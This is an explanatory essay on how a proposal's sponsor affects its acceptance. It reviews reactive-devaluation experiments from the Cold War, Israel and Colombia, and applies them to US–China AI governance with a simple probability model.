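# How the identity of the proposing state affects acceptance of AI governance proposals

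## What is a sponsor effect, and how could anyone detect one?

A sponsor effect occurs when the identity of a proposal's sponsor changes how people judge it. For example, readers may support an arms-reduction text signed by their own president but oppose the identical text signed by a rival state's leader. The cuts, deadlines and inspections are the same in both copies, so only the name can explain the difference. Psychologists tested roughly this contrast on Americans in the 1980s, using the names of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the name changed opinion a great deal. The same question now arises for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, standards and agreements by which states try to steer the technology. It is harder to answer for governments than for members of the public, because governments almost never face the same text twice under different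 names.

### The terms

The sponsor of a proposal is the state, group of states or body that puts it forward and that people publicly identify with it, even if scientists, civil servants or allies drafted it. The sponsor effect is the difference in acceptance of the same proposal that comes only from people associating it with its sponsor. This effect can raise or lower acceptance. For example, the name of an ally or a United Nations body might raise it.

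"Acceptance" also needs a careful definition, because rating a plan as fair, agreeing to discuss it, voting for it and ratifying it are different acts. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. No such treaty followed, but according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the proposal helped lead to the Reykjavik summit that October, which produced no concrete outcome but gave new energy to the arms negotiations. Counting only signatures would class the proposal as a failure, even though it did rather well judged by the talks that followed.

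Reactive devaluation is the lowering of a proposal's rating because an adversary offered it. The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross devoted a chapter to the idea, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995), and later accounts define it slightly more broadly. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) describes a tendency to devalue compromises once someone has offered them, especially if that person is an adversary. An offer can therefore lose some of its appeal even when it doesn't come from an enemy. Stanford students, for instance, thought more highly of plans for their university to divest from apartheid South Africa while the plans were hypothetical than after the university had announced its choice. To isolate the effect of the adversary, a study has to compare the adversary's offer with the same offer from someone else. Comparing it with the same idea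 before anyone had offered it would mix the effect of the adversary with the effect of the offer being made at all.

A rival's reaction to a proposal can have an effect similar to the sponsor effect. In the experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Some read that the other side had accepted it and others that the other side had rejected it, and their views of the concession shifted accordingly. This was not a sponsor effect, because Israel was the sponsor in both versions. Outside the laboratory, the two effects tend to occur together, because people who learn that a rival has proposed something also learn that the rival likes it.

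Arms control agreements, usually between states that might fight each other, limit the number, type, placement or use of weapons. Verification is how the parties check each other's compliance, through on-site inspections, satellites and data exchanges. Verification is relevant to the sponsor effect because a state that can check compliance itself has less need to rely on the sponsor's good faith.

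### Why diplomacy seldom shows the effect cleanly

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let A(t, s) stand for the acceptance that terms t would win if sponsor s put them forward. For any one text the sponsor effect is A(t, own) − A(t, rival). Diplomacy rarely supplies both halves of that subtraction. An observer usually sees one text from the home side, t₁, and a different one from the rival, t₂, and the gap between their receptions breaks down like this:

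A(t₁, own) − A(t₂, rival) = [A(t₁, own) − A(t₁, rival)] + [A(t₁, rival) − A(t₂, rival)]

The left-hand bracket is the sponsor effect, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the terms. Both contain A(t₁, rival), the reception the home side's text would have had if the rival had proposed it. This is the only quantity nobody observed, and without it, a large gap could be due entirely to the sponsor, entirely to the terms, or to any mixture of the two.

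Two proposals can use the same words and still offer different terms. During the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s and early 1990s, both superpowers said that they wanted "strategic stability". Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that they meant different things by the phrase and that each used it to legitimate its own aims. In Cameron's account, the Soviet version rested on keeping the two sides mutually vulnerable and would have constrained Reagan's nuclear build-up. The American version helped to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow and, Cameron argues, prevailed in the START I treaty of 1991. A Soviet official who became wary on seeing "strategic stability" in an American draft may therefore have understood the draft correctly.

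Sometimes the effect of a proposal's sponsor cannot be separated from the effect of its terms, even in principle. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international organisation would have controlled fissionable materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. That objection was to both the sponsor and the terms. The United States was then the only state with the bomb, so the same terms would have had different consequences for the Soviet Union if another state, such as Sweden, had proposed them.

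A proposal's sponsor is hard to separate from its timing, its forum and the relationship between the parties. An offer made the month before a missile deployment has a different value from the same offer made a year later. A plan that a leader announces to the world's press looks more like propaganda than one passed quietly between ambassadors. Bland and Ross observe that when power is unequal, the weaker party tends to respond coolly to the stronger party's unilateral concessions, even when they would improve its position, because the process itself feels humiliating.

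A government may turn down a rival's treaty for any of several reasons, or for several at once, so a refusal is weak evidence of any one of them. Bland and Ross sort the obstacles to agreement into three sets. Structural obstacles include factions or ministries that gain from the stalemate. Tactical ones include holding out for more and bluffing. Psychological ones include loss aversion (people feel losses more keenly than equal gains), overconfidence and reactive devaluation. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, lists reactive devaluation as a separate barrier alongside three others, which are strategic, cognitive and principal–agent (a negotiator's interests diverge from those of the people represented).

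### Four kinds of evidence

An attribution experiment measures a sponsor effect directly and is the best design for showing that one exists. Researchers show everyone the same text but randomly vary who they name as its author. The groups should therefore be alike in everything else, so a gap between their ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the name. The text can be a real proposal. In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when they believed it was Palestinian.

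The experiment's result is hard to interpret. Someone who learns that a rival state wrote a treaty may suspect a hidden loophole or doubt that the rival will keep its word, and these doubts may be justified. The experiment measures such doubts and prejudice together, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from each. It also records responses after a single reading, from people who have heard no speeches against the plan and have nothing at stake.

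A conjoint experiment measures how much the sponsor matters relative to a proposal's other features. Respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, such as the sponsor, the strictness of inspections, the penalty for cheating and the cost. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sponsorship by a rival state lowers that chance by 5 percentage points and strict inspection raises it by 15. The rival could then more than offset the effect of its sponsorship by accepting strict inspections, at least with that public.

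The averages depend on which proposals respondents see, though. If half the proposals are absurdly lenient, the sponsor will look less important than it would among serious drafts. A forced choice also ranks proposals without measuring support for them, because a respondent who dislikes both still has to pick one.

Historical cases lack random assignment, but their stakes are real. The useful ones are those in which a state responded to a rival's proposal and, earlier or later, made a similar one itself. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered to cancel its planned intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had in place, and Moscow dismissed the offer as propaganda. In 1986 Gorbachev proposed removing such missiles from Europe in the first stage of his plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that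 eliminated the whole category. This reversal does not establish a sponsor effect, because other conditions had also changed. The American missiles had since arrived in Europe, so the Soviet Union would now get deployed weapons removed in return for its own, rather than the cancellation of a plan. It also had a new leader. Archives can help with such cases, since they sometimes record what officials said about the offer in private, but they cannot show how Moscow would have responded in 1981 if the same terms had come from a different sponsor.

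Votes on competing drafts provide evidence from more governments. When two rival states submit drafts on the same matter to the same body at about the same time, each member state has to take a position on both. A researcher can compare the drafts line by line and then compare how the same state treated them, which holds the voter fixed in a way most diplomatic history cannot. However, the drafts still differ, and states vote for reasons largely unrelated to the text or their opinion of its sponsor, such as an alliance, a loan, or a bargain over another resolution. Many resolutions also pass by consensus, leaving no recorded votes to analyse. Voting patterns can show that support follows the sponsor's friendships, but only a pair of nearly identical texts with different sponsors can show that the sponsor's name is the cause.

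### Publics, officials and governments

Nearly all the experiments use members of the public because officials are hard to recruit. Peez, of Goethe University Frankfurt, put questions on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to 253 staff members of the US executive branch as half of a paired experiment, a respectable sample size for the field. But if 253 people are split into two equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With 2,000 members of the public, the margin is between 4 and 5 points. An experiment with only 253 officials could therefore easily miss a moderate sponsor effect.

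The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and he found few differences in how the two groups responded. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined that work, in which the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on citizens in only 19 of 162 comparisons. They caution that almost all of those experiments may have had no effect on either group, in which case the results don't show that elites and citizens respond alike to something that does affect them. They did confirm a strong correlation between the attitudes and decisions of elites and those of the public. When generalising from public surveys, it is therefore reasonable to assume that officials hold broadly similar opinions, but less safe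 to assume that they react the same way to a particular cue, such as a rival's name.

A sponsor effect is harder to detect in governments, because a government has no opinion that a survey could measure. It takes a position after ministries have argued over it, and the position may be partly for show. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, sets out the records of Reagan's response to Gorbachev's 1986 plan. In his diary, Reagan favoured replying that the United States shared the overall goals and wanted to work out the details. The minutes of the meeting with his advisers show a harder line, perhaps for the benefit of those in the room who opposed any positive answer. His adviser Paul Nitze recalled that the president first asked why they should wait until 2000. Since these three records of one man's reaction differ, a government's official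 reply is a poor guide to what its leaders thought of the offer.

Governments also decide in groups, and a bias found in individuals might grow or shrink when advisers challenge one another. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large group experiments designed to test whether this happens with reactive devaluation and other tendencies.

Public opinion could still constrain a government that has no sponsor effect of its own, since leaders may fear the headlines if they accept a rival's plan. But leaders act on what they believe the public thinks, and they can be wrong. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. Isolationism differs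 from distrust of a rival's proposals, so the finding does not apply directly, but it does mean that a government might reject a rival's text for fear of a backlash that its voters would not have produced.

### Why the question arises for AI

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the world's leading AI powers, together responsible for most advances in AI. An agreement on the most capable systems would achieve little unless both joined. Each government has issued its own proposals and distrusts the other's, and since 2020 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced chips from China.

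Siddiqui and colleagues also compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from governments and companies, to see how far the two countries worry about the same risks. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. If that is right, disagreement about the dangers is a less likely reason for one side to refuse the other's proposal, and the sponsor's identity is a more likely one. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before the second Trump administration rescinded the executive order on AI that supplied much of the American material. They also deliberately left out international declarations, so the comparison covers only what each country tells its own people. Agreement that AI should be "transparent" or "reliable" may also hide disagreement, as agreement on strategic stability once did.

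The diplomatic record is mixed. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British-hosted summit in 2023, but China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the following summit in Seoul. In 2024 China co-sponsored a United Nations General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had led, so American leadership evidently did not prevent Chinese support in that case. It is unknown how much American leadership reduced enthusiasm for the resolution, in Beijing or elsewhere, because no other state proposed the same text.

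## Do people rate the same proposal lower when a rival is said to have made it?

Usually they do, although the drop ranges from very large to too small to detect. Nearly all the evidence comes from members of the public, many of them students, and most of it concerns the Cold War or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

### Americans judging the Soviet Union

The earliest work dealt with actions rather than proposals. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students to judge actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken, described in similar or identical terms for each country. The students judged an action more favorably when their own country had taken it, which Oskamp called a double standard.

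Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen about 50 actions that both superpowers had recently taken. They used factor analysis to find groups of actions on which the students' answers rose and fell together. Warlike or hostile acts formed the first group for both countries, but the three smaller groups hardly overlapped between the two countries. The students seem to have recognised hostility in either superpower, but to have grouped other actions differently depending on which superpower took them.

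The double standard persisted until the end of the Cold War. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) reused Oskamp's statements that still applied, added newer ones, and put them to American and French-Canadian university students. Both groups showed the double standard, the Americans more strongly. Gender, education and party mostly made no significant difference. The Canadian students were not judging their own country, so loyalty to one's own government can't be the whole explanation, though it may be why the Americans' double standard was stronger.

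However, people's ratings of actions are a poor substitute for their ratings of proposals. An American who approves of an American missile base near the Soviet border but not a Soviet one near Florida need not be biased, because only the Soviet base threatens Americans. A treaty text largely avoids this problem because its terms bind both countries, whoever drafted them.

In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross ran a street survey about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by the United States and the Soviet Union. They credited the plan to Reagan, Gorbachev or a group of unnamed policy analysts, and asked people which country it favoured. When they credited it to Reagan, 90% of respondents said that it favoured the United States or was even-handed, compared with 80% when they credited it to the analysts and 44% when they credited it to Gorbachev.

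The version of the proposal attributed to analysts serves as a baseline for the other two. Compared with it, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so most of the 46-point gap between the two leaders was a penalty for the rival. That penalty is too large to be explained by chance. Even if only 40 people had seen each version, the margin of error on the 36-point gap would be about 20 points. The margin on the 10-point gap would be about 15, so with groups of that size Reagan's bonus could easily be chance.

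Two features of the survey weaken the 46-point result. The question was about who gained from the plan, and someone can think a disarmament plan favours Moscow and still want it. The respondents were also passers-by on a street, so the percentages may not hold for Americans in general. In 1991 the full paper was still under review at a psychology journal.

Gorbachev was both a rival and the other party to the negotiation, while the policy analysts were neither. The Stanford divestment study suggests that being the other party is enough to lower ratings, since students rated a plan lower after their own university announced it. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, cite an unpublished 1994 manuscript by Lepper, Ross and colleagues for the same point, that people devalue offers even from a party they don't see as an opponent. Some of the 36-point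 gap between Gorbachev and the analysts may therefore have had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much, because the students' ratings could also have changed in response to other events between the two surveys, and the students learned from the announcement how far the university was prepared to go.

### Israeli and Palestinian plans

Three studies by Maoz and colleagues come closest to a full attribution experiment on an ongoing conflict. In the first, the researchers showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli plan and named one side or the other as its author. Those who thought the plan was Palestinian rated it lower than those who knew it was Israeli. Any suspicions the Palestinian label raised about the text were mistaken, because the respondents' own side had drafted it.

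In the second study, the researchers showed a Palestinian plan to both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs, and each group rated it lower when it was attributed to the other side. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because a drop among Jewish respondents alone could be due to something particular to them, such as a government that had taught them to distrust Palestinian offers.

The second study also divided the Jewish respondents into hawks, who opposed compromise with the Palestinians, and doves, who favoured it. Israel had a dovish government at the time. When told that a proposal came from that government, Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, much as the Arab respondents did, while Jewish doves did not. People can therefore rate a proposal lower even when it comes from their own government, apparently because they distrust that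 government.

A third study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently once they know who wrote them. If they do, a longer and clearer text might remove the penalty for a rival's proposal. According to Malhotra and Ginges, however, the work of Maoz and colleagues shows that the penalty persisted even when participants had a detailed description of the plan. Careful definitions in an AI treaty might leave less room for suspicion, but this evidence suggests they would not make the sponsor irrelevant.

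In an earlier experiment, Maoz (1999), *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, showed Israeli Jews press reports of an appeal for Israeli concessions. Those told that the appeal came from an American source responded more favourably than those told it came from a Palestinian one, and the size of the difference varied between hawks and doves. This fits the American street survey, in which people favoured the proposal far more when it was attributed to unnamed analysts than to Gorbachev. The Israeli result is narrower, though, because it concerns an appeal for concessions rather than a draft agreement, and the United States was Israel's ally rather than a neutral party.

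### A rival that supports a plan without having written it

Governments often learn what a rival thinks of a plan that the rival did not write, or did not write alone. Some researchers expected this knowledge to reduce support for the plan as much as a rival's authorship does, because of the fixed-pie belief that whatever benefits the other side must harm one's own side equally. Malhotra and Ginges illustrate this belief with a remark by the US congressman Floyd Spence, who said of the strategic arms talks that the Russians would accept only a treaty that served their interests, and that such a treaty could not serve America's.

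In an experiment using news reports, Maoz (2006), in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, found that dovish Israeli Jews thought better of an Israeli concession when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it, as that belief would predict. Hawks' ratings did not depend on the Palestinian response, perhaps because they disliked the concession in any case.

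Malhotra and Ginges found no such penalty. In the spring of 2006 a polling firm telephoned 450 Israelis, 94% of them Jewish, and asked about the Geneva Accords, a plan for a two-state solution that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. Respondents first had to imagine the results of two recent polls, one of Israelis and one of Palestinians. For each poll, they heard that a majority supported the accords, that a majority opposed them, or that there was no information. Each person heard one of the nine possible combinations, chosen at random. Respondents then rated on seven-point scales whether an agreement based on the accords would be good for Israel and whether the parties would successfully implement it, and said whether they would vote for it. The shares who would vote yes were as follows.

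| | Palestinian majority in favour | No information on Palestinians | Palestinian majority against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Israeli majority in favour** | 59.2% | 58.3% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| **No information on Israelis** | 49.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| **Israeli majority against** | 36.0% | 29.8% | 52.1% | 39.3% |
| **Average** | 48.1% | 47.6% | 51.7% | |

Israeli respondents' support for the accords was 18 points higher when a majority of their compatriots favoured them than when a majority opposed them. Palestinian opinion made almost no difference on average. When Palestinians were in favour, 48.1% of respondents would vote yes, compared with 51.7% when Palestinians were against, a gap well within what chance would produce. Palestinian opinion also had no significant effect on whether respondents thought the accords were good for Israel.

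This null result is imprecise, because each of the two Palestinian averages rests on roughly 140 people, which gives the gap between them a margin of error of about 12 points. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point penalty for Palestinian support to an 8-point bonus. The imaginary polls were also not very convincing. On a seven-point scale of agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords, people who had heard of a favourable Palestinian majority averaged 3.5, against 3.0 for people who had heard of a hostile one. But the Israeli polls moved beliefs just as little, from 2.7 to 3.2, and still shifted the vote by 18 points, so a weak manipulation can't be the whole reason for the null result.

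Malhotra and Ginges propose that respondents cared about balance because a deal that only one side likes will probably fail when the parties try to carry it out. When the two peoples' views matched (both for, both against, or no information on either), 55% of respondents would vote yes, compared with 46% when the views did not match. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p < .07), though balance significantly raised ratings of how workable the accords were.

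As the table shows, matching views raised ratings by about 3 points when an Israeli majority favoured the accords, 6 points when there was no information about Israelis, and 19 points when an Israeli majority was against. Most of the preference for balance thus comes from a single group of 48 people, who heard that both publics disliked the plan. They rated the accords as more workable than did people who heard that only Israelis disliked them, which is a little strange, since a plan that two publics dislike should be harder to implement than a plan that only one dislikes. They may have taken the shared dislike as a sign that both sides had given something up. Malhotra and Ginges point to earlier research in which Israelis and Palestinians became more willing to compromise on sacred values if they believed that the other side had to do the same.

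They also report that ratings of workability statistically account for the effect of balance on votes. This finding is weaker than it sounds because respondents rated workability and voted in the same interview, and a person who likes a plan is likely to call it workable.

Some devaluation may remain in the bottom row of the table, which covers Israelis who heard that their compatriots opposed the accords. Among them, 36.0% would vote yes if Palestinians were in favour and 52.1% if Palestinians were against. The 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is only suggestive. If the gap is real, a rival's support hurts a plan most when it is already unpopular at home, and a government whose public likes an agreement need not worry much if the other side likes it too.

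None of this contradicts the attribution experiments by Maoz and colleagues, which varied who wrote a proposal rather than who supported it. Readers have more reason to distrust a text that a rival wrote than one that a foreign public approved of in a poll, because the rival chose every clause and may know of consequences that the reader can't see. The Geneva Accords also had Israelis among their negotiators, so a wary Israeli could assume that somebody had already checked them for traps.

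A rival's endorsement can still reduce support for a proposal. Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz tested this in Colombia with a proposal for special temporary peace districts, part of the settlement between the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Could Colombia’s Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, 44.4% of respondents in the regions that stood to benefit supported the proposal when it was presented simply as part of the peace process. Only 31% supported it when told that the FARC endorsed it.

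The Israeli null is compatible with the Colombian result, because a penalty of 13 points lies inside the range that the Israeli data allow. The endorsers also differed, since the Colombian endorsement came from an armed organisation that people could see as a direct beneficiary, while the Israeli experiment described support from a public. Matanock and Garcia Sanchez (2017) found that Colombians especially disliked parts of a peace agreement that a survey framed as concessions to rebels. Naming the FARC may have lowered support partly by making a benefit for neglected regions look like a reward for the FARC. *Considering concessions*, the published account of the Colombian experiment, points out that electoral provisions help to settle many civil wars but also create a risk for negotiators, because they bring the wider population into the process and voters can then derail it.

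### How large the effect is

The results can't be averaged into one figure because the experiments measured different things. In the street survey, a rival's proposal scored 36 points lower than a neutral source's on a question about who would benefit. The Colombian endorsement lowered support by 13 points. Malhotra and Ginges detected no drop in votes when a rival public approved. This order makes sense because a rival's name bears most directly on who the plan favours, while a vote also depends on how badly people want the conflict to end. As a rough judgement from a handful of studies, a rival's name probably lowers support among a hostile public by 10 to 20 points, and lowers perceived fairness by more. None of the studies estimated this range itself.

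It is also unclear who is most susceptible to these cues. In the 2002 studies, it was the hawks who marked down their dovish government's plan. In the 2006 news experiment, only the doves reacted to the Palestinian response. Malhotra and Ginges found that hawkishness lowered support for the accords but did not change the effect of the polls. Hawks are therefore not consistently more biased. Cues may sway people who have not made up their minds, and whether those are hawks or doves may depend on the plan.

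People with strong feelings about an adversary may bring them to any plan that involves that adversary, even when no proposer is named. In *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses*, Kahn, Liberman and colleagues gave Jewish-Israeli students a generic plan to end the conflict and narrower proposals for joint projects. The students' responses were generally related to their feelings towards Palestinians, such as hatred, compassion and guilt. If feelings like these already affect responses to the unnamed version, an experiment that adds the adversary's name would measure only the extra suspicion the name causes.

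The penalty for the same rival can also change. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, found in a nationally representative survey experiment that Americans were more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary after politicians had used dehumanising images of it. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that the leader matters as well as the state, because hawks may find it easier to win support for reconciliation at home, but the adversary may respond less favourably to their conciliatory gestures. A penalty measured with Gorbachev's name in the 1980s might have been different with Brezhnev's, and it is weak evidence of the penalty for a Chinese or American president's name now.

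### Beyond arms control, and beyond ordinary citizens

The tendency extends beyond peace plans. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on bias in AI systems, cites work by Hanel and colleagues, who gave American Democrats and Republicans politically harmless aphorisms. Members of both parties agreed more with an aphorism when told that a politician from their own party had said it, and less when told that the politician was from the other party. Suspicion of hidden terms probably doesn't explain this result, since an aphorism has no loopholes and nobody has to comply with it.

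The proposer's identity also affects whether people accept offers of money. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* describes an experiment in which men accepted or refused such offers from members of different groups. They refused more often when the proposer's group was more distant and hostile, and competition made them markedly more likely to refuse even fairly generous offers from outsiders. The experiment measured decisions rather than questionnaire answers, though its stakes and groups were very different from those of a treaty.

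Language models show a similar effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which four models agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements without a source. In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The explanation the model generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to share Beijing's position. Here the label lowered trust and also made the statement seem out of character. Human readers might react similarly when a rival proposes limits it has always opposed, but ratings by language models are not evidence that they do.

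There is much less evidence about officials, and no published experiment appears to have shown them the same security proposal under the names of different states. The closest studies address related questions. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) surveyed staff of American foreign-policy think tanks as well as members of the public, but it varied how a hypothetical rising power behaved with its aid and investment, not who wrote a proposal. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy and national-security professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. It found diverse opinions, contrary to worries about a rigid consensus, but many participants also complained of "hawkflation" or "groupthink". An official in that setting might think a Chinese proposal reasonable and still rate it lower in front of colleagues. An anonymous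 survey would miss that reaction, which could matter more to policy than private bias does.

The other large gap is evidence from Chinese respondents, since any sponsor effect on AI agreements would have to be measured in both China and the United States. The closest evidence is about reactions to American conduct, not to American sponsorship of a proposal. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result, as did a survey experiment on trade in Argentina, so the reaction is not uniquely Chinese. Part of it was a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. If the Chinese public responded coolly to an American AI proposal, it might be reacting to American trade policy, and an experiment that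 varied only the proposal's named sponsor would count that reaction as a sponsor effect.

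## When is it reasonable to discount a rival's proposal?

Discounting a rival's proposal is reasonable when the rival's sponsorship is evidence about what the proposal would do. For example, an American might infer that Gorbachev would offer a disarmament plan only if it helped Moscow, and rate the plan lower for that reason. That American is reasoning from evidence, unlike one who rates it lower out of dislike for the Soviet Union.

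### Spence's argument

Floyd Spence, a South Carolina Republican, made the bluntest case for discounting a rival's proposal in a remark about the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons between 1969 and 1979. He said of a treaty that the Russians would accept that "if it is in their best interests, it cannot be in our best interest". Spence later chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and in *House Armed Services Chairman Remarks on China* he expressed similar wariness about Beijing's goals.

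Spence was right that Moscow would not knowingly accept a treaty that harmed it, but the weak step in his argument is the fixed-pie belief. President Carter argued the opposite in 1979, saying that SALT II, the second treaty to come out of the talks, rested on the self-interest of both nations, which shared an interest in reducing the threat of nuclear war (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*). Two countries that can destroy each other both gain if war becomes less likely. They can also both gain if each gives up something the other values more, which Bland and Ross describe as the standard recipe for a successful negotiation.

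The word "best" makes Spence's claim sound stronger than it is. The best possible treaty for Moscow is almost certainly not the best for Washington, because each side would like the other to give up more. But a treaty can leave both sides better off without being ideal for either. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on SALT II quotes a defender of the treaty who conceded that one written without consulting the Soviets would have been more attractive to the United States, but still thought the negotiated treaty was greatly to the advantage of both countries.

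Taken strictly, Spence's argument also rules out every arms treaty with the Soviet Union, because any such treaty needs Soviet consent, and on his reasoning that consent is enough to condemn it. A Soviet official could have used the same argument against anything Washington was willing to sign.

A paper in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 1970s made a more careful case for suspicion. It argued that Moscow treated SALT as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses, while Washington wrongly assumed that the two shared an objective. Even if the paper was right about Soviet motives, a government that wants to win at its rival's expense may find that the only deals it can get benefit both sides. Such motives make a mutually beneficial agreement less likely, and the question is by how much.

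### How much a rival's offer reveals

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when discounting a rival's proposal is reasonable. Any deal is good for both sides, only the home side, only the rival, or neither. Suppose that before anyone proposes anything, the chances of each are as follows.

| The deal would be good for | Mostly opposed interests | Mostly shared interests |
|---|---|---|
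| Both sides | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The home side only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The rival only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neither side | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In both columns, the home side has a 0.5 chance of gaining from a deal picked at random. Suppose instead that the rival proposes the deal, and that it only proposes deals that are good for it. Its offer then rules out the second and fourth rows. If interests are mostly opposed, the remaining rows have chances of 0.1 and 0.4, and the home side gains only in the first, so its chance of gaining falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If interests are mostly shared, its chance rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

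A reader who thinks the two countries mostly want the same things from a treaty should think better of a text on learning that the rival proposed it. If the reader thinks the countries' aims mostly conflict, the same proposal is a reason to think worse of the text, even though the rival behaves identically in both cases.

A deal has a chance b of being good for both sides, h for the home side only, r for the rival only, and n for neither. The home side's chance of gaining is b + h before the offer and b/(b + r) after it. The offer lowers that chance exactly when h × r is greater than b × n, meaning that one side's gain tends to go with the other's loss. Spence's argument is the extreme case in which b is zero, so the home side cannot gain from anything the rival would accept. In the left-hand column, where one deal in ten would benefit both sides, the home side's chance of gaining after the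 offer is one in five.

Governments also make offers they want the other side to refuse, because a refusal will make the other side look bad. Suppose that the rival proposes every deal that is good for it and, for propaganda, half of the deals that are bad for it. The chance that it proposes a given deal is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If interests are mostly opposed, the chance that the rival proposes a deal and the home side gains from it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so a proposed deal has a 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 chance of benefiting the home side. If interests are mostly shared, that chance is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Both results are closer to the original 0.5 than they would be without the propaganda offers, because an offer made for show is weaker evidence of what the rival wants.

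If two states' interests are mostly opposed, a propaganda offer, which the rival hopes to see refused, is more likely to be good for the home side than a sincere one. Suspecting propaganda is therefore a poor reason to think the terms are bad, although it may be a good reason to doubt that the rival would carry them out.

The result would also change if the rival withheld some deals. A spiteful rival might hold back half of the deals that would also help the home side. A rival that wants an agreement might hold back half of the deals that would hurt the home side, because it expects the home side to read them carefully and refuse. The home side's chance of gaining in each case is shown below.

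| What the rival proposes | Mostly opposed interests | Mostly shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Every deal that is good for it | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus half of the deals that are bad for it | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Deals that are good for it, minus half of those that help both sides | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Deals that are good for it, minus half of those that hurt the home side | 0.33 | 0.89 |

In all four rows, the offer lowers the home side's chance below 0.5 if interests are mostly opposed and raises it above 0.5 if they are mostly shared. With these numbers, beliefs about how much interests conflict matter more than beliefs about the rival's tactics.

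Those beliefs vary between people. Maoz and McCauley, in *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, surveyed a representative sample of 550 Israeli Jewish adults about the solutions Israelis were debating in 2002 for the conflict with the Palestinians. People who thought that Palestinians could gain only at Israel's expense were more opposed to compromise. This is what we would expect if people reason as in the model. But the survey measured both attitudes at the same time, so people who already opposed compromise may instead have adopted the zero-sum view to justify their opposition.

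Spence left out that American negotiators had also spent years on SALT II and agreed to it, so it was not just a Soviet offer. To include their judgment in the model, take 100 deals that the rival would accept in the left-hand column, 20 of which are good for the home side. If the home side's negotiators accept nine in ten of the good deals and two in ten of the bad ones, they accept 18 good deals and 16 bad ones. A deal that both sides have accepted then has a 53% chance of being good for the home side, compared with 20% when only the rival's view was known.

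Spence could have replied that American negotiators were not that discerning. One critic in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) said that the United States had been out-negotiated. Bland and Ross give a subtler reason for caution: rivals can sometimes reach an interim agreement because they expect different futures. Each side signs believing that events will favour it, and at least one may be wrong.

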